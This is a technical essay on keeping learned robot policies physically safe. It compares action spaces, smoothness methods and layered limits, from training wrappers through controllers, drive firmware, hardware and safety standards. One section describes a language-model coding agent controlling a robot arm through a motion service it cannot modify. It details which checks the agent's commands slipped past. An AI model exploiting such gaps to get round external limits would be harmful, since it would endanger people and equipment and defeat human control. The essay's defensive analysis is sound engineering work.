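An energy tank can limit the motion that follows if the obstacle suddenly gives way. The spring in the 200 N example holds 20 J, enough to throw an undamped 3 kg tip at 3.7 m/s. A tank that deducts all motor work from a 0.5 J budget would cut the torque after about 2.5 mm of travel, at roughly 0.6 m/s. Setpoint clipping bounds the steady force and also leaves less energy to release. With the offset held to 5 mm, raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m adds only 0.01 J of stored energy. The two limits complement each other, and Zanella and colleagues themselves warn against treating passivity and safety as equivalent.

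The second objection is that a proof applies to a model that only approximates the robot. Mühlbauer and colleagues had to filter their velocity measurements, and they attribute most of the remaining violations, about 0.015 J per test, to sensor noise. Those violations are small, but errors in geometry can matter far more. If an arm brakes at 5 m/s² to stop exactly at a fixture's surface, but the fixture is 3 cm closer than the software assumes, the arm hits it at about 0.55 m/s. A 3 kg tip then carries 0.45 J of kinetic energy, even though every command up to that moment satisfies the proof's conditions.

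## The case for leaving authority with the policy

The limits described so far restrict a policy before anyone knows exactly what its task requires. Some engineers object to this and want the policy to keep broad authority over motion and force, because a restriction that suits one robot can severely limit another, and because training can teach a policy to be gentle where that is useful.

Advocates of leaving authority with the policy find their clearest examples in legged robots. The four-legged Unitree Go1 weighs 12 kg, or about 118 N. When it trots, two feet support it at a time, each carrying 59 N. If an engineer capped the force on each foot at 40 N, the threshold that Martín-Martín and colleagues used for their arm, the robot would collapse. Using less force is usually safer for an arm above a table, but not for a robot that has to stay upright.

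Limits can also prevent an arm from doing useful work. If a stuck drawer takes 60 N to open, the example arm with its setpoint clipped at 30 mm can pull with only 30 N, so it can't open the drawer however long the policy trains. Luo and colleagues removed the virtual spring from the controller for the two most dynamic tasks in HIL-SERL.

### Two robots with opposite needs

Eßer, Margolis and colleagues tested how far the right action space depends on the robot. Their study, *Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills* (2025), covers the Go1, a 50 kg robot called evoBOT that balances on two wheels, and three simulated tasks: balancing a ball, balancing a pole on a cart, and opening a cabinet with a Franka arm. Eßer (2025), in *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control*, his dissertation, gives the full results. He writes the common joint-level action spaces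 as a single law:

$$\tau = c_1 q + c_2 \dot q + c_3 a + c_4 h$$

Here $h$ is the sum of all earlier actions. Direct torque control sets $c_3$ to 1 and the rest to zero. Position control sets $c_1 = -K_p$, $c_2 = -K_v$ and $c_3 = K_p$, so the $c_1$ term acts as a spring that pulls each joint towards its nominal position.

Eßer trained policies for walking or rolling at a commanded speed, with 100 combinations of $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for each robot and three training runs per combination. He scaled the scores so that the best was about 1. The evoBOT scored between 0.71 and 1.00 without a spring and never above 0.68 with one. The Go1 never scored above 0.61 without a spring and reached 1.00 with one, although bad gains could lower its score to 0.04. A spring towards the standing pose helps the Go1 because its joints swing around that pose, but the evoBOT's wheels have to keep turning, and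 a spring pulls them back.

*Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) compared torque, velocity and position control on standard simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, and found that none was best overall. Torque control learned poorly on a simple reaching task but was the better choice for making a simulated figure walk.

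### How the action space shapes the first attempts

One might expect these differences to arise because some action spaces can express motions that others can't. But a position policy can produce any torque $\tau$ if nothing bounds its output, by choosing

$$a = q + \frac{\tau + K_v \dot q}{K_p}$$

This assumes that the policy and the controller update at the same rate. Eßer checked the point by training position, velocity and torque policies to imitate the best policy he had found for each robot. The copies scored between 0.99 and 1.03. A spring under the policy therefore rules out very little by itself, and the restriction comes from the bound on top of it, as with the clip and the stuck drawer.

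Much of the difference arises before the policy has learned anything. An untrained network typically outputs numbers near zero, plus random noise for exploration. Suppose gravity compensation is off on the example arm, so the policy's actions must support the 29 N weight of the 3 kg tip. In a position action space centred on a nominal pose, an output of zero leaves the tip hanging 2.9 cm below that pose. Noise of 1 cm in the setpoint changes the force by 10 N, so the tip wobbles but stays in the task area. In a torque action space, an output of zero lets the tip fall, and it hits a table 30 cm below after a quarter of a second, at 2.4 m/s. From then on, the policy learns mostly from an arm lying on the table, and it has to learn to apply a steady upward force of 29 N before it reaches many of the states that the task rewards.

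For a wheel, torque commands suit early exploration better than position targets. Random torques roll the wheel back and forth, which is a reasonable start for learning to drive. A position controller with a fixed setpoint acts like a spring, and at a stiffness of 10 Nm/rad it opposes a full turn with about 63 Nm.

Eßer tested this explanation by changing only the policy's initial behavior. Before reinforcement learning began, he trained a torque policy to copy the torques of an untrained position policy. On the Go1, this brought the torque policy's final performance close to that of position control. The reverse pretraining helped only partly on the evoBOT, and initial behavior seemed to matter less on some of the other tasks. On the cabinet task, a torque policy that began by behaving like a position policy performed best.

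Eßer and colleagues conclude that the starting policy and the controller's behavior between policy decisions explain much of the practical effect. To examine the controller's behavior, they varied the policy's rate between 25 and 200 Hz. Recalculating the torque 200 times per second usually worked better than holding it until the next policy decision, particularly for position control.

This helps the case for broad authority. If a compliant controller helps mainly by giving learning a good start, a designer can imitate that start and then leave the policy free. Lamarr Institute's *Action Space Design*, a summary by two of the researchers, recommends plotting a random policy's positions, velocities and torques before choosing an action space. But the falling-tip example also supports limiting that authority. The choice that speeds up learning also determines how violent the first attempts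 are, and an imitated start constrains the policy only until its first update.

### What the 2026 comparisons recommend

In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to pick up or push a small block using a 64-by-64-pixel image from a camera on the wrist. They ran PPO ten times for each action space in simulation, then tested selected policies on a real Franka arm without further training. In simulation, every action space reached at least 98% success at picking. The table shows the results on the real arm, from 12 picking trials and 10 pushing trials per action space. All columns except the number of picks are medians.

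| Action | Successful picks | Jerk while picking | Distance pushed | Collisions while pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 12 of 12 | 16 m/s³ | 40.5 cm | 8 |
| Change of joint position | 12 of 12 | 53 m/s³ | 10.4 cm | 0 |
| Change of tip pose | 5 of 12 | 27 m/s³ | 5.0 cm | 0 |
| Tip velocity | 0 of 12 | 25 m/s³ | 0 cm | 2.5 |

Azimi and colleagues recommend joint velocity, which also performed best in the larger study by Aljalbout and colleagues. But the smoothest action space produced the most collisions, mostly forceful contacts with the edges of the block. It also moved the block about four times as far as any other, so it had more opportunity to collide. Azimi and colleagues found contact gentler with the two position-based action spaces, which they attribute to the underlying impedance controller, whose stiffness they had reduced by hand. Low jerk in free motion is therefore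 poor evidence of gentle contact.

Azimi and colleagues and Varin and colleagues used different controllers that could both be labeled "tip control", which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Varin and colleagues found that policies learned fastest with impedance control at the tip. Azimi and colleagues, who got weak results for tip actions, used a controller that converts each tip command into joint angles with a geometric model of the arm, so errors in that model cause errors in the motion.

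For imitation learning, Feng and colleagues compared tip poses with joint positions, as well as the absolute and relative actions discussed earlier, across more than 500 trained models. They used a benchmark simulator and real one-armed and two-armed robots, and placed objects on a 6-by-6 grid so that every policy faced the same spread of starting positions. With a simple network trained to reproduce the demonstrated action, relative joint actions averaged 79.7 and relative tip actions 78.4. The gap was wider with flow matching, a generative method that gradually turns noise into an action, where joint actions averaged 88.0 and tip actions 82.9. Tip actions did better when a policy had to work on two different robots or started from a large pretrained model.

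Feng and colleagues recommend relative joint actions for the best performance on a single robot, and end-effector actions for transfer between robots. They also found that relative actions work best when the robot observes the scene more often. In their main experiments, the robot executed 30 relative actions or 60 absolute ones between observations, which takes one or two seconds respectively at 30 Hz. During that time, even a policy that has learned to be gentle can't respond to an unexpected contact, so the controller beneath it has to soften the collision.

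### Torque control for legged robots

Direct torque control leaves the policy with the most authority. Azimi and colleagues review earlier work in which torque control outperformed position control on quadrupeds. On two-legged robots, it transferred better from simulation to hardware. In both cases, learning was slower.

Eßer found that switching from velocity to torque commands made the real evoBOT balance more smoothly and efficiently. With velocity commands, the hand-written motor controller tracked small speeds inaccurately, which wasted energy while the robot balanced in place. Torque commands bypassed that controller.

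In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) argue that position-based policies adapt less well to different terrain. Their torque policy for the Unitree B1, a heavier quadruped, runs at 3.5 m/s and climbs stairs without a camera or other sensor to detect the terrain ahead. These results come only from simulation.

Hardware results are available from Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, and they complicate the case for full authority. GPO (growing policy optimization) starts with a small range of torques and widens it during training. If $a$ is the network's raw output, the robot receives

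$$\tilde a = \beta_t \tanh\!\left(\frac{a}{\beta_t}\right), \qquad \beta_t = a_{limit}\,e^{-e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

The function $\tanh$ passes small inputs almost unchanged and levels off at 1, so the torque never exceeds $\beta_t$. With the published values of $k$ and $t_0$, $\beta_t$ starts at about 13% of the full limit. Liao and colleagues show that the variance of the learning signal has an upper bound proportional to $\beta_t^2$, so at the start this bound is less than 2% of its final value.

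The policies were trained in simulation and run on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. The comparison included DeCAP, an earlier imitation method, with and without help from position control. The table shows the number of successes in 10 trials.

| Policy | Push from the side | Difficult terrain | Push from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque, growing range (GPO) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Torque, fixed range (PPO) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
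| DeCAP, torque only | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| DeCAP with position control | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The two torque policies that had the full range from the start did worst. Torque control outperformed position control only when its range was restricted at first. The variance explanation is less certain, because Schneider and colleagues found that more accurate learning signals didn't reliably go with better learning. The schedule also matters, since policies trained badly in Liao and colleagues' own experiments when the range widened at a constant rate.

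### Smoothness without hard limits

Engineers who want to preserve the policy's authority still need to prevent jerky commands, which wear out gearboxes. Their most common tool is a penalty in the reward for changing the action:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much reward the policy loses for each change in its action. The penalty comes only after the robot has made the jerky movement. A constant action incurs no penalty, so the policy can hold the setpoint deep inside the table or keep lowering it by the same amount at every step.

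CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness) puts the penalty into the training of the network instead of the reward. Mysore and colleagues introduced it in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The policy maximises

$$J = J_{\pi} - \lambda_T L_T - \lambda_S L_S$$

$$L_T = \tfrac12\lVert \mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t+1})\rVert^2, \qquad L_S = \tfrac12\lVert \mu(s_t) - \mu(\tilde s_t)\rVert^2$$

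$J_\pi$ is the ordinary learning objective and $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$. The temporal term $L_T$ makes consecutive actions similar. The spatial term $L_S$ does the same for the actions in a state and in a slightly perturbed copy, $\tilde s_t$, so that sensor noise doesn't make the output jump. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) reports that CAPS made control of a quadrotor drone much smoother and saved power. *L2C2* (2022) warns that too much of this regularization may prevent the policy from learning the best behavior.

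Researchers disagree about whether both the spatial and temporal terms are necessary. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) omits the spatial term because the temporal term had more influence on smoothness in the CAPS experiments. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the temporal term may be enough. If two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other.

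Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and increases its weight from zero:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{RL} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\,L_T$$

$\mathcal L_{RL}$ is the usual training loss, $k$ is the number of steps so far and $K$ is the total. Ahn and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with two algorithms. The average return was at least as high as that of the unregularised policy in all ten combinations. For a four-legged figure trained with PPO, a score for high-frequency changes in the actions fell from 1.46 to 0.13, while the return doubled.

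The design is not meant to protect the robot early in training. A tenth of the way through, the penalty has a tenth of its final weight. Ahn and colleagues state that they want a smooth final policy, not smooth behavior throughout training. In addition, CAPS and CATS smooth only the average action $\mu$, not the exploration noise that the robot also executes during training.

Generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), from *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), smooths the noise itself. Ordinary exploration draws a new random number at every step. In gSDE the noise depends on the state:

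$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + W\,\phi(s_t)$$

The network learns the features $\phi(s_t)$, and the algorithm redraws the random matrix $W$ only every $n$ steps. Between redraws, similar states receive similar noise, so the arm makes a sustained detour instead of trembling. This reduced wear during training, and the method allowed SAC to learn directly on three real robots.

However, exploration noise that persists over several steps can make the arm press harder than noise that changes at every step. If the random actions of up to 5 cm from the earlier example are held for ten steps at a time, the setpoint typically wanders 91 cm in 100 steps instead of 29 cm. A blocked arm comes close to this case because its observations barely change, so $W\phi(s_t)$ keeps pushing the setpoint in the same direction until the next redraw.

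A low-pass filter doesn't depend on learning at all. It mixes each new action with the previous output:

$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,a_t$$

From the very first action, the output can change by no more than $1-\rho$ times the width of the action range. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and the setpoint may lie anywhere in a 20 cm range, the setpoint moves at most 4 cm per step, which adds up to 40 N against an obstacle. The filter doesn't limit where the setpoint ends up, though, and it adds a delay. Behind a steadily moving command it lags by

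$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

steps. That is four steps in this case, or 0.4 seconds at 10 Hz. The delay also slows the policy's escape from contact. If the example arm presses with 100 N and the policy moves its setpoint back to the surface, the arm still presses with 33 N half a second later and 11 N after a full second. The same filter in a 1,000 Hz loop lags by only 4 ms, but it spreads a jump in the setpoint over little more than 10 ms, so the arm still jerks.

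### Gentleness that comes too late

Supporters of hard limits object that a policy can't learn from a penalty to avoid large contact forces until it has produced such forces and been penalized for them. Even if only one step in a thousand did damage, the PPO hammering policies of Varin and colleagues would have caused 110 damaging events with impedance control, and 450 with torque control, before they became competent.

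Advocates of conservative limits can respond by making them temporary. A schedule like GPO's caps torque from the first step, which no penalty does. Liao and colleagues note that engineers often tighten torque limits early in training and relax them later. A torque cap doesn't limit speed in free air, so designers would also need a velocity limit during this period. The remaining dispute is whether to remove the limits once the policy performs well. Good average performance is weak grounds for removing them, since even the trained wiping policy of Martín-Martín and colleagues once triggered the safety stop.

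### How much simulation helps

Early exploration does almost no harm when a policy trains in simulation. Azimi and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated arms at once, and none of the simulated collisions with the floor damaged anything. Most of the evidence for broad authority comes from policies trained this way, including those on the Go1, the Go2 and the evoBOT. For walking robots, training in simulation resolves much of the concern about early damage.

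A policy trained in simulation may behave differently on the real machine. In Azimi and colleagues' picking task, tip-velocity policies succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation but never on the real arm, which often drifted into unstable postures or left the workspace. Contact forces are especially sensitive to small errors. Suppose a policy has learned in simulation to press on a table with 5 N by placing the arm's setpoint 5 mm below the surface. If the real table is 2 cm higher and the policy doesn't adjust, the setpoint is 25 mm below the surface and the arm presses with 25 N.

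Simulation also doesn't help when the robot has to keep learning on the job. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* calls for more training directly on real robots but acknowledges that this raises safety problems.

Researchers who train freely in simulation often bring limits back for the hardware. Azimi and colleagues left the policy's joint-velocity outputs unscaled in simulation, but multiplied them by 0.20 for picking and 0.15 for pushing on the real arm. They ended any trial in which the gripper left a predefined workspace. They also imposed a boundary 45 cm in front of the robot's base when the policies that commanded changes in tip pose kept dragging the block towards the base.

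## The case for enforcing limits outside the learning software

Most of the limits described so far are implemented in code, often on the same computer as the policy. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective functions still work when something breaks, starts with how that code can fail. A researcher may raise a clip to speed up an experiment and forget to lower it, a new script may send commands straight to the arm without clipping them, or the program may crash and stop enforcing its limits. On this view, a limit is a safety function only if the learning program can't change or skip it and it still works after that program crashes. A mathematical proof doesn't remove this requirement. The proof for an energy tank, for example, assumes that the tank's code runs at every tick.

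A command usually passes through four layers between the network's output and the moving joint, and engineers can place a limit in any of them.

| Layer | What it can sense | How fast it reacts | Who can alter it | How it fails | Does the learner know it acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wrapper | Whatever the policy observes, including images | One policy step, often 33 to 100 ms | Anyone who edits or launches the training script | Someone removes it, other code bypasses it, the program crashes | Yes, if the program records the changed action |
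| Real-time controller | Joint angles, speeds and torques | 1 to 10 ms | Whoever configures the controller | Wrong setting, software bug, missed deadline | Only if the controller reports the command it applied |
| Drive firmware and the robot's control unit | Motor current, joint angle, time since the last message | About 1 ms for torque, tens of milliseconds for a time-out | The manufacturer, and users for some settings | Faulty sensor, threshold set too high | Usually of a stop, less often of a reduced torque |
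| Hardware | Nothing, apart from what a person at the emergency stop sees | At once, or about a second for the person | Someone with tools | Wear, breakage, a person looking away | Only through the effect on the motion |

### The policy wrapper

A wrapper is code around the policy that changes its actions before they leave the program. LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, has a setting called `max_relative_target` that limits how far a new target may be from a motor's current position. For the two-armed Aloha robot, the default limit is 5 degrees per request. At the end of a half-metre lever, 5 degrees is about 4.4 cm of travel, which would produce about 44 N on the example arm if a table blocked the tip. Because the limit applies to each request, the permitted speed rises with the request rate, from 50 degrees per second at ten requests per second to 150 at thirty.

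When the cap takes effect, the code in LeRobot's *Add safety limits on relative action target* logs a warning with the requested and clamped movements. The warning isn't passed to the policy, so training may link the result to an action that the robot never carried out.

The cap is also easy to remove. Trossen Robotics, which sells arms that work with LeRobot, shows users how to set the cap on the command line and how to turn it off, once they feel confident, by setting it to null. Users have a reason to turn it off because, according to the company's documentation, it can make remote control less smooth.

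A wrapper's one advantage over every layer below it is that it can use the camera image and the task description. It can therefore allow 5 cm of motion in free space and 1 mm when the gripper holds a circuit board.

### The real-time controller

Moving the limit into the fast loop separates it from the training script, but usually not from the lab's configuration files. Many research robots run their controllers on the open-source framework ros2_control. According to the development version of its *Controller Manager* documentation, `enforce_command_limits` clamps each command to the limits in the robot's description file and is on by default. The documentation for Jazzy, an older release that the project still supports, lists the default as off. A lab that moves an unchanged configuration from the newer version to the older one can therefore lose its limits.

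A program can't change this setting while the controller is running, which gives some protection against a misbehaving learner. A person can still disable the limits for a single joint, or for one type of command to that joint, with one line in the description file. The code that enforces the limits has also had bugs. The ros2_control release notes list fixes to position and velocity limit enforcement in April 2025, and a fix in July for limiters that crashed when a joint accepted several types of command.

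A fast controller can also combine limits that work poorly apart. A torque clip alone lets an arm accelerate in free air, as the first table showed. The older controller that ROS documents for the PR2, a two-armed research robot, reduces the permitted torque as the joint speeds up:

$$\tau_{max} = -k\,(v - v_{+})$$

Here $v$ is the joint's speed, $v_+$ its speed limit and $k$ a gain. Applied to the tip of the example arm, with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s and a gain of 200 N per m/s, the rule allows a push of 50 N at standstill, 20 N at 0.15 m/s and none at 0.25 m/s. Above that speed, the controller brakes. The rule depends only on the joint's measured speed, so it holds whatever the policy commands, as long as the loop keeps running.

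Franka's rate limiter protects less than its name suggests. According to the documentation of Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the library through which users send real-time commands to the arm, the limiter restricts acceleration and jerk for motion commands and the rate of change for torque commands. It is on by default, and users can turn it off with one argument in the call that starts the control loop. The limiter runs on the user's workstation, and its bounds are constants in a source file. Franka Robotics' *Program Listing for File rate_limiting.h* (2023) sets the torque rate limit to 1,000 Nm per second minus 0.001, just below the value at which the arm aborts the motion. The limiter therefore mainly prevents unnecessary aborts, for instance after lost network packets, and leaves the arm's full range available. Franka advises users to switch it off for the first tests of a new control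 loop, because limiting the rate of a jerky signal can make the arm unstable.

### Drives, control units and time-outs

The arm's own control unit checks what the workstation sends. From successive position commands, Franka's unit computes the velocity, acceleration and jerk, and it aborts the motion if any of them is too high. The velocity limit depends on the distance to the joint's end stop, as Franka Robotics specifies:

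$$\dot q_{max}(q) = -\dot q_{offset} + \sqrt{2\,\ddot q_{dec}\,(q_{end} - q)}$$

where $\ddot q_{dec}$ is an assumed deceleration, $q_{end}$ the position limit and $\dot q_{offset}$ a safety margin. The result can't fall below zero or exceed the joint's general limit. For the first joint, it is 1.8 rad/s at 0.5 rad from the end stop and 0.44 rad/s at 0.1 rad. This is the braking-distance argument behind kinematically feasible action ranges, with the manufacturer's numbers, in a unit that the policy can't edit.

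Franka's unit also triggers a "reflex", a halt, when its estimate of the external force or torque exceeds a threshold. Users choose the threshold and have to raise it for tasks that involve contact, because otherwise a firm grasp or a push against a surface stops the arm. The program can clear most errors with a single command and continue without a person. A training script that does this automatically may drive the arm into the same fixture every few seconds. Franka says these features "by no means conform with any safety norm".

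Crashes need different protection, because a crashed program sends no bad command for a limit to clip. Engineers use a watchdog, a timer that stops the motors unless new messages keep resetting it. Franka's control unit stops the loop after 20 missing packets in a row, or 20 ms. Until then, it holds the last torque or acceleration constant. If the last command to the example arm was a 100 N push in free air, the tip gains 0.67 m/s before the watchdog acts. If a torque limit clips that push to 30 N, the tip gains 0.2 m/s. A shorter time-out would also reduce the speed gained.

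A watchdog detects missing messages only on the connection it monitors. If the policy freezes but the 1,000 Hz control loop beneath it keeps running, the motor drives still receive a new command every millisecond, and their time-out never expires. If the last action was a position, the arm moves to that setpoint and stays there, where it may keep pressing on something. If it was a velocity that the controller adds up into a setpoint, the arm pushes harder and harder on any obstacle. The system therefore needs one time-out between the policy and the controller and another between the controller and the drives.

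Servo motors often have a current limit in their firmware as well. Current is roughly proportional to torque, so this limits how hard each joint can push. But on many inexpensive servos, the program that sends the targets can also rewrite the limit over the same cable. The limit stays in place if the program crashes, but a bug in the program could overwrite it.

Several of the learning systems above used UR arms from Universal Robots, which builds its limits to a stricter standard. According to the company's *Safety Functions Table*, the force limit covers the tool point and the elbow. The arm continuously calculates how much torque each joint may apply without exceeding that force, and the joints stay within that amount. *UR safety made easy* (2019), also from the company, states that the limits on power and force are always active and that users can configure a normal and a reduced value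 for each. Users cannot change an internal limit on joint torque, which the company's user manual, *e Series Gebruikershandleiding*, describes as a factory setting.

If the arm exceeds that torque limit, or its safety system detects a fault such as a cut emergency-stop wire, it performs a Category 0 stop, which immediately removes power from the motors. But Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the safety system doesn't protect the end effector, so a learned policy can still close a gripper too hard. Also, when the force limit stops the arm, the standard controller, not the safety controller, moves it back from the contact, so the certified function doesn't guarantee that the arm will release whatever it has trapped.

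### Limits in the hardware

Hardware can limit force regardless of what the network outputs. For example, a motor that can produce only 20 Nm pushes with at most 40 N at the end of a half-metre lever. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control in the Era of Foundation Model-enabled Robotics* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists series elastic actuators, which place a spring between the motor and the joint. The spring softens shocks because the heavy motor and its gears no longer hit an obstacle together with the link. It doesn't prevent a strong steady push, since the motor can keep winding the spring up.

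A soft surface at the point of contact also helps. Without damping, the peak force of an impact is

$$F = v\sqrt{k\,m}$$

with $k$ now the stiffness of the contact. If the example tip hits a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m at 0.5 m/s, the peak is 274 N. Adding a rubber tip with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, which compresses together with the surface, lowers it to 83 N. No controller needs to react, which is fortunate, because the first peak arrives after about 29 ms with the rubber tip and 9 ms without it, usually before a 10 Hz policy makes its next decision.

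Emergency stops belong to this layer because pressing the button cuts power or triggers a stop without going through the policy. They are limited by how quickly a person reacts. If an observer needs a second to notice a problem and press the button, a tip moving at 0.5 m/s will travel half a metre before the stop begins. An emergency stop can end a long, forceful push, but it comes too late for most collisions.

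### TriFinger's five checks

Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues (2020), in *TriFinger*, combined several layers in a robot that researchers can leave alone with an unpredictable learning algorithm. The robot has three fingers with three joints each and costs about $5,000. A program called the back-end passes every command to the motors. It can run as a separate process from the user's code, which never addresses the motors directly. The system makes five checks:

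- The back-end monitors when actions arrive. It expects one every millisecond and shuts the robot down if an action is substantially late.
- The motor board has a time-out of its own. If the computer crashes and messages stop, the board switches the motors off.
- If a joint goes beyond a preset angle, a position controller pulls it back into the permitted range. This keeps the fingers from hitting the electronics.
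- The software clips the requested torque so that the current can't overheat the motors.
- The software adds damping to every joint, so that the fingers can't reach excessive speeds.

The two timing checks cover different failures. The back-end detects when a neural network takes too long, but it runs on the computer and stops when the computer does. The motor board's check works without the computer. Users can weaken the back-end's check by configuring the back-end to repeat the last action when a new one is late. A slow network then leaves the motors under an outdated torque, and the motor board doesn't detect the delay because it still receives messages.

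Clipping and damping also work better together. With a 30 N clip and added damping of 110 N per m/s, the example tip's speed in free air levels off at 0.27 m/s, as long as the software clips the policy's command before subtracting the damping. If it subtracted the damping first, a 1,000 N command would still exceed the clip at that speed, so the damping would have no effect.

The checks ignore collisions between the fingers and with objects, because the hardware can withstand them. The motors drive the joints with little gearing, so an impact pushes the joints back instead of breaking a transmission, and the fingertips are soft. Wüthrich and colleagues trained a policy from scratch to move the fingertips to random targets, with no further protection in the user's code. Training took 700 episodes, or 23 minutes of motion. The fingers jerked and often collided at first, but by the end they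 reached their targets to within about 2 cm. In a separate test, two robots of a sturdier design made random motions for a week, including collisions, and nothing broke. A single finger moving in free space lasted 79 days before a belt snapped, and in a second test it lasted 72 days before a shell broke. Wüthrich and colleagues caution that so few runs are weak statistical evidence.

TriFinger also handles reporting well. Its software records both the actions the user requested and the actions the motors received, and users can include the latter in the policy's observations. However, the checks are meant to protect a robot that touches things gently, and Wüthrich and colleagues don't present them as protection for a person's hand inside the workspace.

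The same group later restricted its users further in a public competition, described in *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023). The group ran outside teams' policies on seven of the sturdier robots without supervision. The teams supplied only the function that maps observations to actions. The control loop ran on the organisers' server, where participants could not edit it, and each robot tested itself after every run.

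### What makes a limit a safety function

Safety standards specify how well a safety function must withstand failures. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a machine's control system from performance level a to e. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours (114 years) of continuous operation. The standard also defines design categories, and in Category 3 no single fault may disable the safety function. Universal Robots' *Safety description and functional safety details* (2022) lists the company's e-Series arms as level d and Category 3, certified by the testing body TÜV Nord. A clip in a Python script can't meet either requirement, because one typing error can remove it and nobody has measured how often that happens.

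A second clip adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that a wrapper and a real-time controller each fail in one hour out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a crash of the computer that runs both, they coincide in about one hour out of ten thousand, a hundred times as often. The risk of shared failures is the main argument for a separate safety controller and for TriFinger's separate time-out.

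ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, applies these grades to particular functions. Its 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, gives more detailed functional-safety requirements and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety, which is relevant to who can alter a limit. In guidance based on an earlier edition, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says robots that rely on limited force around people usually need reliable monitoring of speed, position, and either force or torque. Speed matters because the arm keeps moving while a force-triggered stop takes effect.

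European law adds a rule about machine learning in safety functions. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA. (The original text said 14 January, but IBF Solutions documents a later correction.) The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess before sale. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another, according to Baker McKenzie's *Machinery Regulation* (2024), is machinery with such systems built in.

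The wording ties the obligation to the safety function, so a learned policy operating under a separate, fixed force limit doesn't fall into these categories merely because it learns. A manufacturer that relied on a learned critic to decide when an arm must stop, like the gate Fang and colleagues used to filter corrections, would have a much harder time arguing that the critic falls outside them. The regulation gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep protective functions out of the network.

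It is less clear whether a network that has stopped learning still counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a product testing and certification company, argues that it does, because training has already produced the unpredictability that the rule addresses. On that reading, most machine-learning components that perform safety functions would need the stricter assessment. This interpretation isn't definitive, because Intertek sells such assessments and the phrase could also describe only systems that keep changing in use.

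### When a model writes the robot's code

Coding agents make it more urgent to enforce limits outside the learning software, because they write and run new programs while the robot is operating. No engineer has reviewed those programs, and a limit inside one applies only if the agent includes it. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available vision-language model, control a UR3e arm this way. The model could call nine basic operations, such as moving the tool or closing the gripper, or write scripts that combined them.

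Every request for motion, whether from a direct call or a script, went through a service that the model couldn't modify. The service moved any target position outside a workspace box back inside it, and capped linear speed, joint speed and gripper force. It also started with the motors locked. The model could unlock them with one of the nine operations, so the lock prevented accidental motion at start-up but didn't restrain the model. The service also ran fast feedback loops. In one, the tool descended in small steps and stopped when the measured force changed, so the arm didn't have to wait for a slow language model to notice contact.

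The model attempted nine tasks with stacking cups, a shape sorter and rings, five times each. It completed 30 of the 45 trials without help. Over 15.8 hours and 1,034 motion commands, the arm triggered seven protective stops, and the operator pressed the emergency stop once. Every command had passed the service's checks, but there was still about one stop per 130 commands.

Most of the stops happened because the checks covered only one point, between the fingertips. In two trials the model turned the tool 90 degrees in mid-air. The point stayed inside the box, but the gripper's body swung towards the arm in one case and into the table in the other. In other trials the model lowered a closed gripper onto a cup, or open jaws onto the shape sorter, and pressed the object into the table. In one trial, it mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and pushed a cube at it with increasing force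 until the arm stopped.

These results support using several layers. The model could not change the service's limits, and the arm's built-in protection caught forceful contacts that the service had allowed. The operator was still needed when the gripper swung towards the arm. The stops show what the service's checks missed, but Talwar and colleagues ran no trials without the service, so the number of stops it prevented is unknown.

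### One bad command through four layers

Suppose the example arm's tip rests on the table when a corrupted camera image leads the policy to place the setpoint 50 cm below the surface. With no limits, the spring would ask for 500 N, or 250 Nm from a joint half a metre away. (The figures below leave out the arm's own weight.)

If the wrapper works, it moves the setpoint to 5 cm below the tip, and the arm presses with 50 N. If someone has set the wrapper's limit to null, the real-time controller receives the full 50 cm. The controller clips the joint torque to 30 Nm, which it reaches after 30 ms if the torque can rise by 1 Nm per millisecond. The arm then presses on the table with 60 N.

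If a software update also disables that clip, the request for 250 Nm reaches the arm's control unit. If the request arrives as a single jump, a check like Franka's aborts the motion, because the torque would rise 250 times as fast as permitted. If the controller instead moves the setpoint over half a second, the torque rises by only 0.5 Nm per millisecond and passes that check. A force limit like Universal Robots', set to 150 N, then holds the joint at 75 Nm.

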